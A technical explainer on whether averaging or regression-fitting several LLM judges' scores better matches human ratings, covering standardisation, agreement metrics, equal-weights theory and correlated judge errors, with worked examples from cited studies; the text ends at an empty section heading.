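# Averaging LLM Judges' Scores or Fitting a Linear Regression to Them: When Each Improves Agreement with Human Ratings

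## What the judges produce and how agreement with people is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or compare pieces of text in place of a human rater. The texts are usually also written by language models, such as answers to users' questions, summaries and draft medical reports. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted a substitute for human rating, which is slow and expensive. In their tests, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

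The simplest way to combine several judges' scores for the same output is to take their mean, which requires nothing beyond running the judges. Another way is to collect human ratings for some of the outputs and fit a linear regression that predicts those ratings from the judges' scores. People use LLM judges to avoid the labour of human rating, so the regression is worthwhile only if it improves agreement with people enough to justify that labour.

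### What comes out of a judge

The prompt determines the form of a judge's output. Zheng and colleagues prompted judges to pick the better of two answers (or declare a tie), to grade a single answer, or to grade an answer with a reference solution provided. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) asked for scores from 1 to 5 on the quality of hospital diagnoses. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) asked for a whole number from 0 to 100. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) used both scores between 0 and 1 and counts of the errors in a report.

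A higher error count means a worse report, so error counts should correlate negatively with human ratings of quality. Bologna and colleagues therefore report the absolute value of each correlation, which is fine for one judge at a time. But anyone averaging an error count with a quality score needs to flip the count's sign first, or the two will partly cancel. A regression doesn't need this step because it can give the error count a negative weight.

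Pairwise verdicts must be coded as numbers before they can be combined. In *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) code a verdict for answer A as 1, a verdict for answer B as 0, and a tie or an unreadable reply as ½. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) converts scores into verdicts by checking which of two answers scored higher. Converting a verdict back into scores can't recover how far apart the two answers were, because the verdict doesn't record it.

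### Why use more than one

Individual judges have biases. Zheng and colleagues showed judges pairs of very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1 in 24%. They also found that some judges preferred padded answers to concise ones. There were some signs that judges favoured their own output, but too little data to confirm it. Those models are long out of date, but newer judges also differ widely in how they score. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 judge configurations with workers' ratings of AI-written responses on a nine-point scale. On average, Claude Opus 4.7's scores were 3.2 points below the workers' ratings, and Llama-3.3-70B's were 0.9 points above them.

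A panel is a set of LLM judges whose scores on the same items are combined. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) argued for choosing judges from different model families, so that no one model's bias toward its own writing dominates. Their other reasons were that their three small models together cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4 Turbo, and that no single judge was best in every setting they tried.

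Asking one judge the same question repeatedly is a poor substitute for asking several judges. Tiwari ran each of two small judges three times on 300 responses, and LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97% of them. Its scores correlated only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters. Averaging its repeated scores could do little to improve that agreement, because they contained almost no random noise and its errors recurred in each run.

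### The two formulas

Write $s_1, \dots, s_K$ for the scores that $K$ judges give to one item. Averaging uses

$$\bar{s} = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_K}{K}.$$

Regression combination uses

$$\hat{y} = b_0 + b_1 s_1 + b_2 s_2 + \dots + b_K s_K,$$

where the constant $b_0$ and the weights $b_1, \dots, b_K$ are the numbers that make the squared differences between $\hat{y}$ and the human ratings as small as possible in total. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, describe the same contrast more generally, as one between a fixed rule and a learned function of the score vector. Bologna and colleagues tried both formulas on three judges of radiology reports, fitting the regression to 500 rated examples, and combining judges raised agreement with radiologists by up to 9.9%.

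Averaging is a special case of the regression formula, with $b_0 = 0$ and every weight equal to $1/K$. Least squares minimizes squared error over all possible coefficients, including these, so on the items used for the fit, the regression's squared error can never exceed that of the mean, even if the judges' scores are pure noise. Because a comparison on those items can't show which method agrees better with people on new items, the human-rated items have to be split into a calibration set, used to fit the weights, and a test set, used only to measure agreement after every choice is final. Zhu and colleagues use separate items for ranking the judges, fitting, choosing among the fitted candidates, and testing.

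Agreement also depends on whose ratings are used. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries rated by both experts and crowdworkers. The same judge's scores correlated 0.43–0.61 with the three experts' ratings and 0.03–0.07 with the five crowdworkers'. Weights fitted to one group's ratings may therefore not predict another group's well.

### Measuring agreement

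Suppose people rate five answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a 0–5 scale, and a judge scores the same answers 1, 3, 2.5, 3.5 and 5.

Pearson's correlation $r$ measures how close the paired scores lie to a straight line. With $s_i$ for the judge's score on item $i$ and $y_i$ for the human rating,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}},$$

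where the bars now denote means over the items. Here that gives $8.5/\sqrt{8.5 \times 10} = 0.92$.

Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks. The judge's ranks are 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 and the human ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, so Spearman's correlation is 0.90.

Kendall's tau measures how often the judge and people order pairs of answers the same way. Five answers make ten pairs, so if the judge orders nine of them as people do and one the other way, tau is $(9 - 1)/10 = 0.80$. Ties need a correction, which tau-b includes. Tau is usually well below the other two measures on the same data. Bologna and colleagues note that $r \approx 0.7$ can correspond to a tau of about 0.5, so a tau of 0.45 in one paper and a Pearson correlation of 0.60 in another may come from judges of similar quality.

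Mean squared error is the average of $(s_i - y_i)^2$. The judge's errors are 0, 1, −0.5, −0.5 and 0, so its mean squared error is 1.5/5 = 0.30. Unlike with the correlations, a lower value means better agreement.

Now change the judge's scores without changing anything about which answers it prefers.

| Judge's scores | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall's tau | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
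| As given | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| All one point lower | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.30 |
| All divided by 5 (a 0–1 scale) | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 7.15 |

No correlation moves, and the squared error goes up more than twentyfold. (Spearman and tau are immune to bending as well: squaring every score leaves both alone and takes Pearson from 0.92 to 0.90.) An identity shows where the extra error comes from. With $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_y$ for the standard deviations of the judge's scores and the human ratings,

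$$\text{MSE} = (\bar{s} - \bar{y})^2 + (\sigma_s - \sigma_y)^2 + 2\sigma_s\sigma_y(1 - r).$$

The first term is the error from scoring too high or too low overall, and the second is the error from spreading the scores too widely or too narrowly. The correlation appears only in the last term.

Averaged judges can rank responses much as people do and still score them too low. Bassett and colleagues averaged three judges, and for diagnostic accuracy the mean had a Spearman correlation of 0.68 with expert panels but was about one point too strict on a five-point scale. Averaging can't correct an error that all the judges share, because the mean of three scores that are each a point too low is also a point too low. Lyu and Thompson's ensembles ordered responses slightly better than the typical judge prompted with examples, but scored them about 1.3 points lower than the workers did. To show what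 ranking measures miss, they imagine a worker who rates five summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 and a judge that rates the same summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The order is identical, but if a summary needs at least a 7 to be acceptable, the worker accepts three and the judge accepts none.

A regression can easily remove a constant shift through $b_0$, so claims of improvement are easy to misread. With only one judge, fitting $b_0 + b_1 s_1$ may greatly reduce the squared error, but it doesn't change the strength of the Pearson correlation because it only shifts and stretches the scores. A regression over several judges can also raise the correlation, but only by weighting them differently from the mean, and a drop in squared error doesn't show that this has happened. Lyu and Thompson also fitted corrections to human ratings, using isotonic calibration, which can change the spacing between scores but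 never reverses their order. Average bias fell to almost nothing, but the corrected scores still explained at most 8.5% of the variance in workers' ratings. The scale was therefore easier to fix than the ordering, even though part of the unexplained variance is human noise that no judge could predict, since only one worker rated each response.

"Variance explained" is $R^2$, which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the human ratings. It rescales squared error, so it is equally sensitive to shift and stretch.

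For pairwise verdicts, the mean squared error is called the Brier score. The human preference is 1 if people chose answer A and 0 if they chose B, and the panel's output is a probability that people prefer A. If people chose A, B and A in three comparisons, and the share of judges voting for A was 1, 1/3 and 2/3, the squared errors are 0, 1/9 and 1/9, and the Brier score is their mean, 0.074. A panel that split two to one for the answer people preferred every time would have the same perfect accuracy but a worse Brier score, 0.111. A panel that always outputs ½ scores 0.25, which is a useful baseline for reading Brier scores from hard datasets.

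Papers whose judges assign categories tend to report Cohen's kappa, the share of matching labels corrected for matches expected by chance. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses Pearson as a first screen and then kappa, because correlation alone doesn't show that two raters give the same labels. Papers also differ in how they group items. Some compute one correlation over all items, while others, such as *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, compute a correlation among the answers to each question and then average the results. Only the pooled correlation reflects whether a judge gives higher scores to questions that drew better answers overall.

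### Three judges to work with

A hypothetical panel of three judges, A, B and C, illustrates the algebra. All three score the same items, which people also rate. A judge's validity is the Pearson correlation between its scores and the human ratings. An inter-judge correlation is the Pearson correlation between two judges' scores.

| | Validity | Correlation with A | Correlation with B | Correlation with C |
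|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.60 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Judge B | 0.55 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Judge C | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |

We assume these values have no sampling error. We also assume the scores are standardised, so we subtract each judge's mean from that judge's scores and divide by the judge's standard deviation, which puts all three judges on the same scale.

The three judges' correlations with human ratings are unremarkable. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found correlations with experts from 0.40 to 0.94 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.69. A and B are a little below that median, and C is about as good as the small judges that Tiwari tested. A and B agree with each other more than either agrees with people, so B may add little to A. C agrees with people much less than A and B do, but its scores have little in common with theirs, so it isn't obvious by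 eye whether C belongs in the panel or how much weight it should get.

Judge A is the best single judge here by construction. In practice, someone has to identify the best judge from human ratings, and how they do so affects the size of any gain from combining judges. A gain is not guaranteed. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine leading models on three datasets, and the best one matched or beat the whole panel in every condition. Human ratings can also be expensive. Bassett and colleagues put the cost of their two-specialist panels at roughly $40 a case, or about $12,000 for the 300 cases they reviewed, though that covered working out each diagnosis as well as scoring. The practical question is whether combining the judges beats using the best one, and whether the improvement justifies collecting the human ratings it requires.

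## Averaging scores without human labels

Averaging has four steps, none of which uses human ratings: point every judge's scores in the same direction, deal with missing or unreadable outputs, put the judges on a common scale, and take the mean or median for each item.

Averaging LLM judges' scores goes back to the "panel of LLM evaluators" that Verga and colleagues proposed in 2024. Their panel consisted of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. It took a majority vote when the judges marked answers as correct or incorrect, and averaged their scores when they rated answers from 1 to 5, because three judges often produced no clear majority on that scale. The panel's ranking of models had a Pearson correlation of 0.917 with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. The best single judges, Haiku and GPT-3.5, reached 0.883. But on questions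 from the HotpotQA dataset, Haiku alone agreed slightly more with human graders (a kappa of 0.873) than the panel did (0.867). Most ensembles of LLM judges still average or vote, as Ahn notes in *AGORA* (2026).

### Direction and missing scores

Averaging requires higher numbers to mean better outputs for every judge, so any score that runs the other way has to be reversed, for example by multiplying it by −1. The judge's prompt determines the direction, so finding it doesn't require human ratings. In the running example, leaving C's scores reversed would cut the three-judge mean's correlation with human ratings from 0.636 to 0.448. A reversed judge's scores will usually correlate negatively with the other judges' scores, which is easy to check.

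Off-the-shelf tools may leave users to reverse or rescale scores themselves. Comet's *LLM Juries*, the documentation for a function in the evaluation library Opik, has an example that averages the scores of a hallucination judge, a compliance-risk judge and a helpfulness judge. The first two are named for faults and the third for a virtue, but the function averages their raw values, and the documentation includes no step for reversing or rescaling them.

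If a judge returns several numbers for one item, it is better to reduce them to one before combining judges. In the wargame panel of *Thumb on the scale* (2026), each judge set a difficulty and a modifier, which together implied a probability of success. On one ruling, four judges' difficulties ranged widely, from 11 to 17, but the implied probabilities were closer together, at 0.50, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.75. Taking the median difficulty and the median modifier separately can pair two numbers that no judge chose together, and it gave a different result from the median probability on 307 of 378 rulings. Means are safer here because the difference between two means equals the mean of the differences.

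Scores can be missing by design or by accident. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), five judges scored up to 302 responses, but none could score a model from its own provider, which left Gemini with 199 scores and Grok 4.3 with 204. Qwen Plus's content filter also blocked two responses. Other scores are missing because the software couldn't parse the judge's reply. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), a benchmark in which LLMs rate debate speeches, marks these replies as −1 in its score distributions. Anyone averaging such data has to remove the −1s first, because two 4s and a −1 average to 2.33 instead of 4.

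Retrying a failed request often recovers the score. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026), in *No-Harm-Jury*, used five models to rate the harmfulness of medical answers from 0 to 1. Their software retried failed requests with simpler output formats and converted the replies back to that scale. Recent models seldom fail if the format is simple. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, asked 12 models for short structured replies and parsed every reply from more than 110,000 calls. A few values were not on the permitted scale, so Sunkavalli changed them to the nearest permitted score and kept the originals.

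When a judge's score is missing, averaging the remaining raw scores adds a new error if the judges differ in severity. On Brazilian practice-exam essays scored from 0 to 1,000, Sunkavalli found that Llama-3.3-70B scored 30 points above the human ratings on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below them. If these two form a panel and Sonnet's score is missing for one essay, that essay's average will be about 110 points too high compared with the others.

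Standardising each judge's scores before averaging removes most of this error. But a judge that skips its own provider's outputs scores a different mix of items from the other judges, which affects its mean and standard deviation. It is better to compute these from only the items that every judge scored, then use them to standardise all of the judge's scores.

### A common scale

If every judge scores every item, subtracting each judge's mean (the first step in standardising) does not change the order of the items' average scores, because a harsh judge lowers every average by the same amount. Sunkavalli's 12 judges differed in severity by up to 219 points, yet their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56.

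Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, because a judge whose scores vary widely has more influence on a raw mean than one whose scores barely vary. Asking all the judges to use the same scale doesn't prevent this. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), which used pairs of responses labelled as chosen and rejected, the chosen responses nearly always got high scores, often above 8 out of 10, and the rejected ones scored only slightly lower. A judge that uses only the top of the scale will have little influence on a raw mean. Converting scores from different scales to a common range doesn't help either. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), scores converted to 0–100 still varied substantially with the scale in the prompt.

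Ranks are the main alternative to standard scores. This method replaces each score with its position among that judge's scores, gives tied items the average of their positions, and averages the ranks across judges. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman accepts either method in his summary of research on equal weights, which Cook quotes in *Robustness of equal weights* (2013). Ranks limit the influence of extreme scores and don't depend on how evenly a judge spaces its grades. But they discard the distances between items and work poorly when there are many ties. On a 1–5 scale, *Reference-Free Rating* found that Llama 70B gave the chosen response a strictly higher score in only 50.1% of pairs. Ties also narrow the spread of a judge's ranks, so a judge with many ties loses influence unless the ranks are standardised too. Standard scores are the better default for judges that give only a few distinct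 scores.

Both conversions are relative to a particular set of items. Averages for later items are comparable with the old ones only if they use the stored means and standard deviations. The averages also lose the human scale, so a standardised mean of 0.4 is above average for the set, but converting it into a grade out of five takes human ratings. Losing the scale doesn't matter if only the order counts. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) found that every LLM it tested gave higher scores than human reviewers, with less variation, and measured agreement by rank correlation because funders use panel scores as a ranking.

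Standardising may change little when the judges already use a scale in similar ways. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer 420 questions and score one another from 1 to 10. Standardising each judge's scores produced a ranking that correlated 0.979 with the raw ranking, and no model moved more than two places. They also fitted a statistical model with a fixed severity for each judge, another way to handle missing scores, and no model moved more than one place. But each model's overall score was an average of thousands of scores, so differences between judges were much more likely to cancel out than they are for a single answer.

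Pairwise verdicts are already on a common scale, so researchers usually average them directly. When judges give probabilities, as in *Who can we trust?* (2026), a judge whose probabilities are near 0 or 1 influences the average more than one whose probabilities are near ½, whether or not its confidence is justified.

### Mean or median

The median suits scores that represent discrete verdicts. In *FactoryBench* (2026), three judges graded answers about industrial machines as 0, ½ or 1, and at least two of them agreed on 99.4% of 6,617 answers, so the median was almost always the majority verdict. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, also uses the median of three judges. When they give 1, 1 and 0, the median is 1, while the mean is 0.67, a score no judge gave. If a judge is excluded because it shares a vendor with the model under test, the benchmark averages the other two,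 since two judges who disagree have no majority. On the two dimensions that called for the most professional judgement, switching from the median to the mean would have changed more than half of the scores by over 0.05.

That comparison doesn't show which rule agrees better with people, but *JudgeBlender* (Rahmani, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2024) tested this with three small models that rated search results for relevance on a four-point scale. Averaging agreed with human labels slightly better than four versions of majority voting did when measured by Krippendorff's alpha, and slightly worse when measured by Cohen's kappa. The best and worst rules differed by about 0.02 or less on each measure.

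For graded scores, the mean uses more of the information than the median does. If three judges have independent, normally distributed errors of equal size, the error variance of their median is about 35% larger than that of their mean. However, one wildly wrong score can't move the median far. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa chose the median partly because judges had strong biases, such as Gemma3-27B, whose social harm scores averaged 2.08 times the panel's. Standardising would also correct a constant bias like this, but they wanted to flag any answer with a harm score of at least 0.4, and that threshold has no fixed equivalent on a standardised scale. With standardised scores, the median is mainly useful against occasional outliers. The algebra below applies only to the mean.

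### How well the mean agrees with people

Let $z_1, \dots, z_K$ be the standardised scores of $K$ judges and $y$ the standardised human ratings. Let $\bar r$ be the judges' average validity and $\bar\rho$ the average correlation between two different judges. The mean and the sum of the scores have the same correlation with $y$, so we can work with the sum.

Each judge's covariance with $y$ equals its validity, because both variables have a variance of 1. The covariance of the sum with $y$ is therefore the total of the validities, $K\bar r$. The variance of the sum has $K$ terms equal to 1, one for each judge, and $K(K-1)$ terms for pairs of different judges, which average $\bar\rho$. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation of the sum gives

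$$r_{\text{mean}} = \frac{K\bar r}{\sqrt{K + K(K-1)\bar\rho}} = \frac{\bar r\sqrt K}{\sqrt{1+(K-1)\bar\rho}}.$$

Dawes derived this result in a footnote to *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). It holds exactly, even if the judges have very different validities.

In the running example, the validities add up to 1.45 and the variance of the sum is $3 + 2(0.70 + 0.20 + 0.20) = 5.2$. The mean's validity is $1.45/\sqrt{5.2} = 0.636$, compared with 0.60 for A.

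Adding judges helps less and less. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, split the variance of an average into a part that shrinks as the panel grows and a part that stays. For standardised scores, the variance is $\bar\rho + (1-\bar\rho)/K$. With a very large panel only $\bar\rho$ is left, so the mean's validity approaches a ceiling of

$$\frac{\bar r}{\sqrt{\bar\rho}}.$$

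The table shows how many times the average judge's validity the mean can reach.

| Average inter-judge correlation | 2 judges | 3 judges | 5 judges | 10 judges | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.29 | 1.46 | 1.67 | 1.89 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| 0.8 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.12 |

Real panels can be close to the bottom row. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark with three LLM judges, the judges' scores correlated on average about 0.65 with a human rater's and about 0.83 with each other. With those averages, the formula gives a correlation with the human rater of 0.69 for the three-judge mean and a ceiling of 0.71. Adding two judges to the first raises the correlation by about 0.04, and any number of further judges like them could add only about 0.02 more. Li and colleagues found that a panel of 32 had only about two effective votes, meaning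 that about two independent judges would carry the same information. Repeated runs of a single judge are an extreme case, since their correlation can be close to 1.

### When the mean beats the better judge

The mean of standardised scores can't do worse than the average judge, provided the average validity is positive. Beating the best judge is harder. Take two judges with validities $r_1$ and $r_2$, where $r_1$ is the larger, and a correlation of $\rho$. Their mean beats the better judge if

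$$\frac{r_1+r_2}{\sqrt{2(1+\rho)}} > r_1, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \frac{r_2}{r_1} > \sqrt{2(1+\rho)} - 1.$$

| Correlation between the judges | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest ratio of validities at which averaging breaks even | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The more strongly two judges' scores correlate, the closer the weaker judge's validity must be to the stronger judge's for their mean to beat the stronger judge alone. At a correlation of 0.9, the weaker judge needs 95% of the stronger judge's validity, and even then the mean can't gain much.

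In the running example, B's validity is 0.92 times A's, and the two judges correlate 0.70. The threshold at that correlation is 0.84, so B is above it, and the mean of A and B has a validity of 0.624. C's validity is 0.50 times A's, and it correlates 0.20 with A. This ratio is just below the threshold of 0.55 for that correlation, and averaging A with C gives a validity of 0.581, which is worse than A alone.

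C still belongs in the panel, because adding it to the mean of A and B raises the mean's validity from 0.624 to 0.636. C makes up a third of the three-judge mean instead of half, so its errors affect the mean less, while its scores still differ from those of A and B. C needs a validity of about 0.33 to improve on A alone, but only about 0.27 to improve on the mean of A and B. Deciding which judges belong in a larger panel therefore requires the formula for the whole panel, not the two-judge condition.

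Without human ratings, you can calculate every correlation between judges but none of their validities (their correlations with human ratings). You can therefore work out how similar in quality the judges would need to be for averaging to help, but not whether they are that similar. Averaging without labels partly assumes that no judge is much better than the rest, and it doesn't always help. *Debatable Intelligence* found that combining three weak judges raised agreement with human ratings by five points, while combining the strong ones had no effect.

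### When one judge's scores vary more

Without standardising, each judge's weight in the mean is proportional to its standard deviation. Suppose C's scores have three times the spread of A's and B's. The raw mean's correlation with human ratings is then

$$\frac{0.60 + 0.55 + 3(0.30)}{\sqrt{1 + 1 + 9 + 2(0.70 + 3(0.20) + 3(0.20))}} = \frac{2.05}{\sqrt{14.8}} = 0.533.$$

The panel's validity was higher than A's and is now lower, although no judge's assessment of any item has changed. The raw mean becomes less valid than A once C's spread is more than about 1.7 times that of the others. A bigger mismatch can easily arise by accident. If A and B score from 1 to 5 and C scores from 0 to 100, C's spread could be 25 times theirs. The mean's validity would then be 0.34, little better than C's own 0.30.

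Unequal spreads can also help by luck. If A were the judge with three times the spread, the raw mean would reach 0.647, slightly better than the standardised mean, because A deserves extra weight. But the spread of a judge's scores is a poor guide to their quality, and it is impossible to tell without human ratings whether a mismatch helps or harms. Dawes called it "nonsensical" to weight incomparable variables equally without standardising them. Standardising takes one line of code and no human ratings, so the fair comparison for a regression is the standardised mean. A regression that beats a raw mean may overstate the value of the labels.

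### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Research on equal weights is much older than LLM judges. Dawes's paper was about predicting outcomes such as students' grades from several measurements. Dawes called a linear model "improper" if its weights were not fitted to the outcome, for example if they were all equal. Each predictor was standardised, and its sign was chosen in advance. The table compares correlations with the outcome from three of the studies that Dawes summarised.

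| Outcome | People | Predictors | Equal weights | Regression, new cases | Regression, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| First-year graduate grades | 90 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings | 111 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

The regression necessarily did best on the cases used to fit it. On new cases, it did worse than equal weights in both small studies but clearly better in the study with 861 patients. Learned weights can therefore do better than equal weights, but they need enough data.

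One reason is that moderate changes to the weights have little effect on the result, which Dawes called a "flat maximum". If $X$ and $Y$ are standardised and uncorrelated, $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ correlate at 0.80. If $X$ and $Y$ correlate at 0.70, as A and B do, the two combinations correlate at 0.96. LLM judges tend to correlate strongly with one another, so better weights often improve the result only slightly.

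Einhorn and Hogarth (1975) argued analytically for unit weights, meaning a weight of 1 on every predictor. Unit weights aren't estimated from the data, so they have no estimation error, whereas a regression fitted to a small sample can give the worse of two predictors the larger weight. They also derived the lowest possible correlation between a unit-weighted score and a regression's. This minimum rises as the predictors become more correlated and falls as their number grows, so the two methods can differ more on a large, varied panel of judges than on a small one whose members mostly agree.

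This assumes that every predictor has some value. If C is replaced with a judge whose scores are pure noise, the three-judge mean's agreement with human ratings drops to 0.548, well below A's. Averaging can't give a useless judge a weight of zero, so someone has to exclude it from the panel.

Some methods estimate unequal weights without human ratings. Ahn's AGORA uses a model from educational testing to infer each item's quality and each judge's reliability from the pattern of scores. Ahn points out that the mean is good enough if judges are equally reliable. If they differ, the estimated weights beat the mean once there are enough items, and the number needed falls as the mean's shortfall grows. On three benchmarks, AGORA's scores correlated better with human ratings than those of the other methods tested, including the mean. *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (Chen, Ji and colleagues,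 2025) used a related method to weight judges' scores when choosing among candidate answers, but it made little difference. The chosen answers scored 67.8 on average across four datasets with weighting and 67.4 with plain averaging.

AGORA's model assumes that judges' scores are independent once an item's true quality is known, so it treats agreement between judges as a sign of reliability. In the running example, A and B agree with each other much more than with C, so a simple linear version of the model would give each of them about 11 times C's weight. The resulting score has a validity of 0.631, slightly below the 0.636 from equal weights, because part of what A and B agree on is a shared error that can't be separated from quality using their scores alone.

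## When the judges make the same mistakes

Two judges' scores can correlate because both judges track quality or because both make the same errors. Human ratings make it possible to separate the two. Subtract from each judge's scores the part that the human ratings predict, and call the remainder the judge's error. If two judges have validities $r_1$ and $r_2$ and their scores correlate at $\rho$, their errors correlate at

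$$\frac{\rho - r_1 r_2}{\sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}}.$$

In the running example, this is 0.55 for A and B, 0.03 for A and C, and 0.04 for B and C. A and B make many of the same mistakes. C makes more mistakes than either, but its mistakes are nearly unrelated to theirs.

### The effective number of votes

A formula from survey statistics, which Kohli applied to LLM judges, converts correlated errors into a number of votes. Suppose $k$ judges' errors all have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\bar\varphi$. The error of their mean then has variance $\sigma^2(1+(k-1)\bar\varphi)/k$. With $n$ judges whose errors are independent, it would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the effective number of votes:

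$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\varphi}.$$

Independent errors give $k$ votes, and identical errors give one. Kohli's nine judges had an average error correlation of 0.391 on the main dataset, so they had $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) = 9/4.128 = 2.18$ effective votes. At that correlation, extra judges soon stop mattering:

| Number of judges | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 32 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
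| Effective votes | 1.00 | 1.68 | 1.95 | 2.18 | 2.44 | 2.56 |

A panel can have at most $1/\bar\varphi$ effective votes, where $\bar\varphi$ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Reducing this correlation helps far more than adding judges, since nine judges with an average error correlation of 0.20 would have about 3.5 effective votes.

The formula doesn't measure how good the votes are. In the running example, adding C to A and B raises the number of effective votes from 1.3 to 2.1, but it only raises the mean's validity from 0.624 to 0.636, because C is a weak judge.

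The formula also assumes equal weights. If every judge has the same validity and every pair of judges has the same correlation, equal weights are optimal by symmetry, so the ceiling applies to any weighted sum of the scores. A regression can therefore beat the mean only if the judges differ in validity or in their correlations with each other.

### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli's three main datasets test language inference. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the better of two explanations for what happened between two events. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. He used 1,000 items from each dataset, split equally among those with high, moderate and low agreement between people. The nine judges came from seven model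 families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kohli also ran them on RewardBench, where they picked the better of two answers.

| Percentage correct | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the nine judges | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Votes weighted by accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
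| Dawid–Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Independent votes (simulated) | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |
| *Effective votes* | *2.18* | *2.35* | *2.48* | *1.99* |

The simulation in the fifth row kept each judge's error rates for each correct label and level of item difficulty, but drew the judges' votes independently of one another. The real panel fell 7 to 22 percentage points short of the simulated one. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, which would almost never happen if they were independent. Unanimity is much weaker evidence than it looks, because when all nine judges gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence.

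Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. On MNLI, the errors of judges from the same family correlated only about 0.05 more than those of judges from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most correlated errors of any pair, at 0.60. These results weaken Verga and colleagues' case for mixing families. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the effective votes from 2.18 to 1.94. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

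Some of the correlation between the judges' errors comes from items on which people split almost evenly. The majority label on these items is nearly a coin toss, and all the judges who chose the other label count as wrong together. Kohli estimated that ten people would have only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes by the same measure, so people share errors too, though considerably fewer than the LLM judges did.

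Kohli then tried weighting the votes. The Dawid–Skene method, from 1979, uses only the pattern of agreement to estimate how often each judge confuses one label with another, and weights the judges' votes accordingly. Like AGORA, it treats agreement as a sign of reliability, and on MNLI it did worse than a simple majority. Accuracy weighting uses the correct labels to fit the weights on some items, then tests them on others. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between majority voting and independent voting on any dataset. Kohli concluded that the correlation between judges is the bottleneck and that no weighting scheme can get around it.

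That conclusion goes further than the results support. The judges' accuracies on MNLI ranged only from 64% to 72%, so weights based on accuracy were nearly equal and could rarely change the outcome of a vote. Giving all the weight to the best judge is also a form of weighting, and it would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. Kohli identified the best judge using the same labels that measured its accuracy, which inflates that accuracy, but a lead of 6.5 points over 1,000 SNLI items is unlikely to be due to chance.

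Kohli also tested weights that account for correlations between judges' errors, as a regression's weights do. These closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than majority voting on AlphaNLI. Learned weights helped on LLMBar, a benchmark that tests whether judges can recognise which answer follows the instructions. Unequal weights can therefore recover part of what a panel loses to shared errors, but they are hard to estimate reliably.

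### Thirty-two judges

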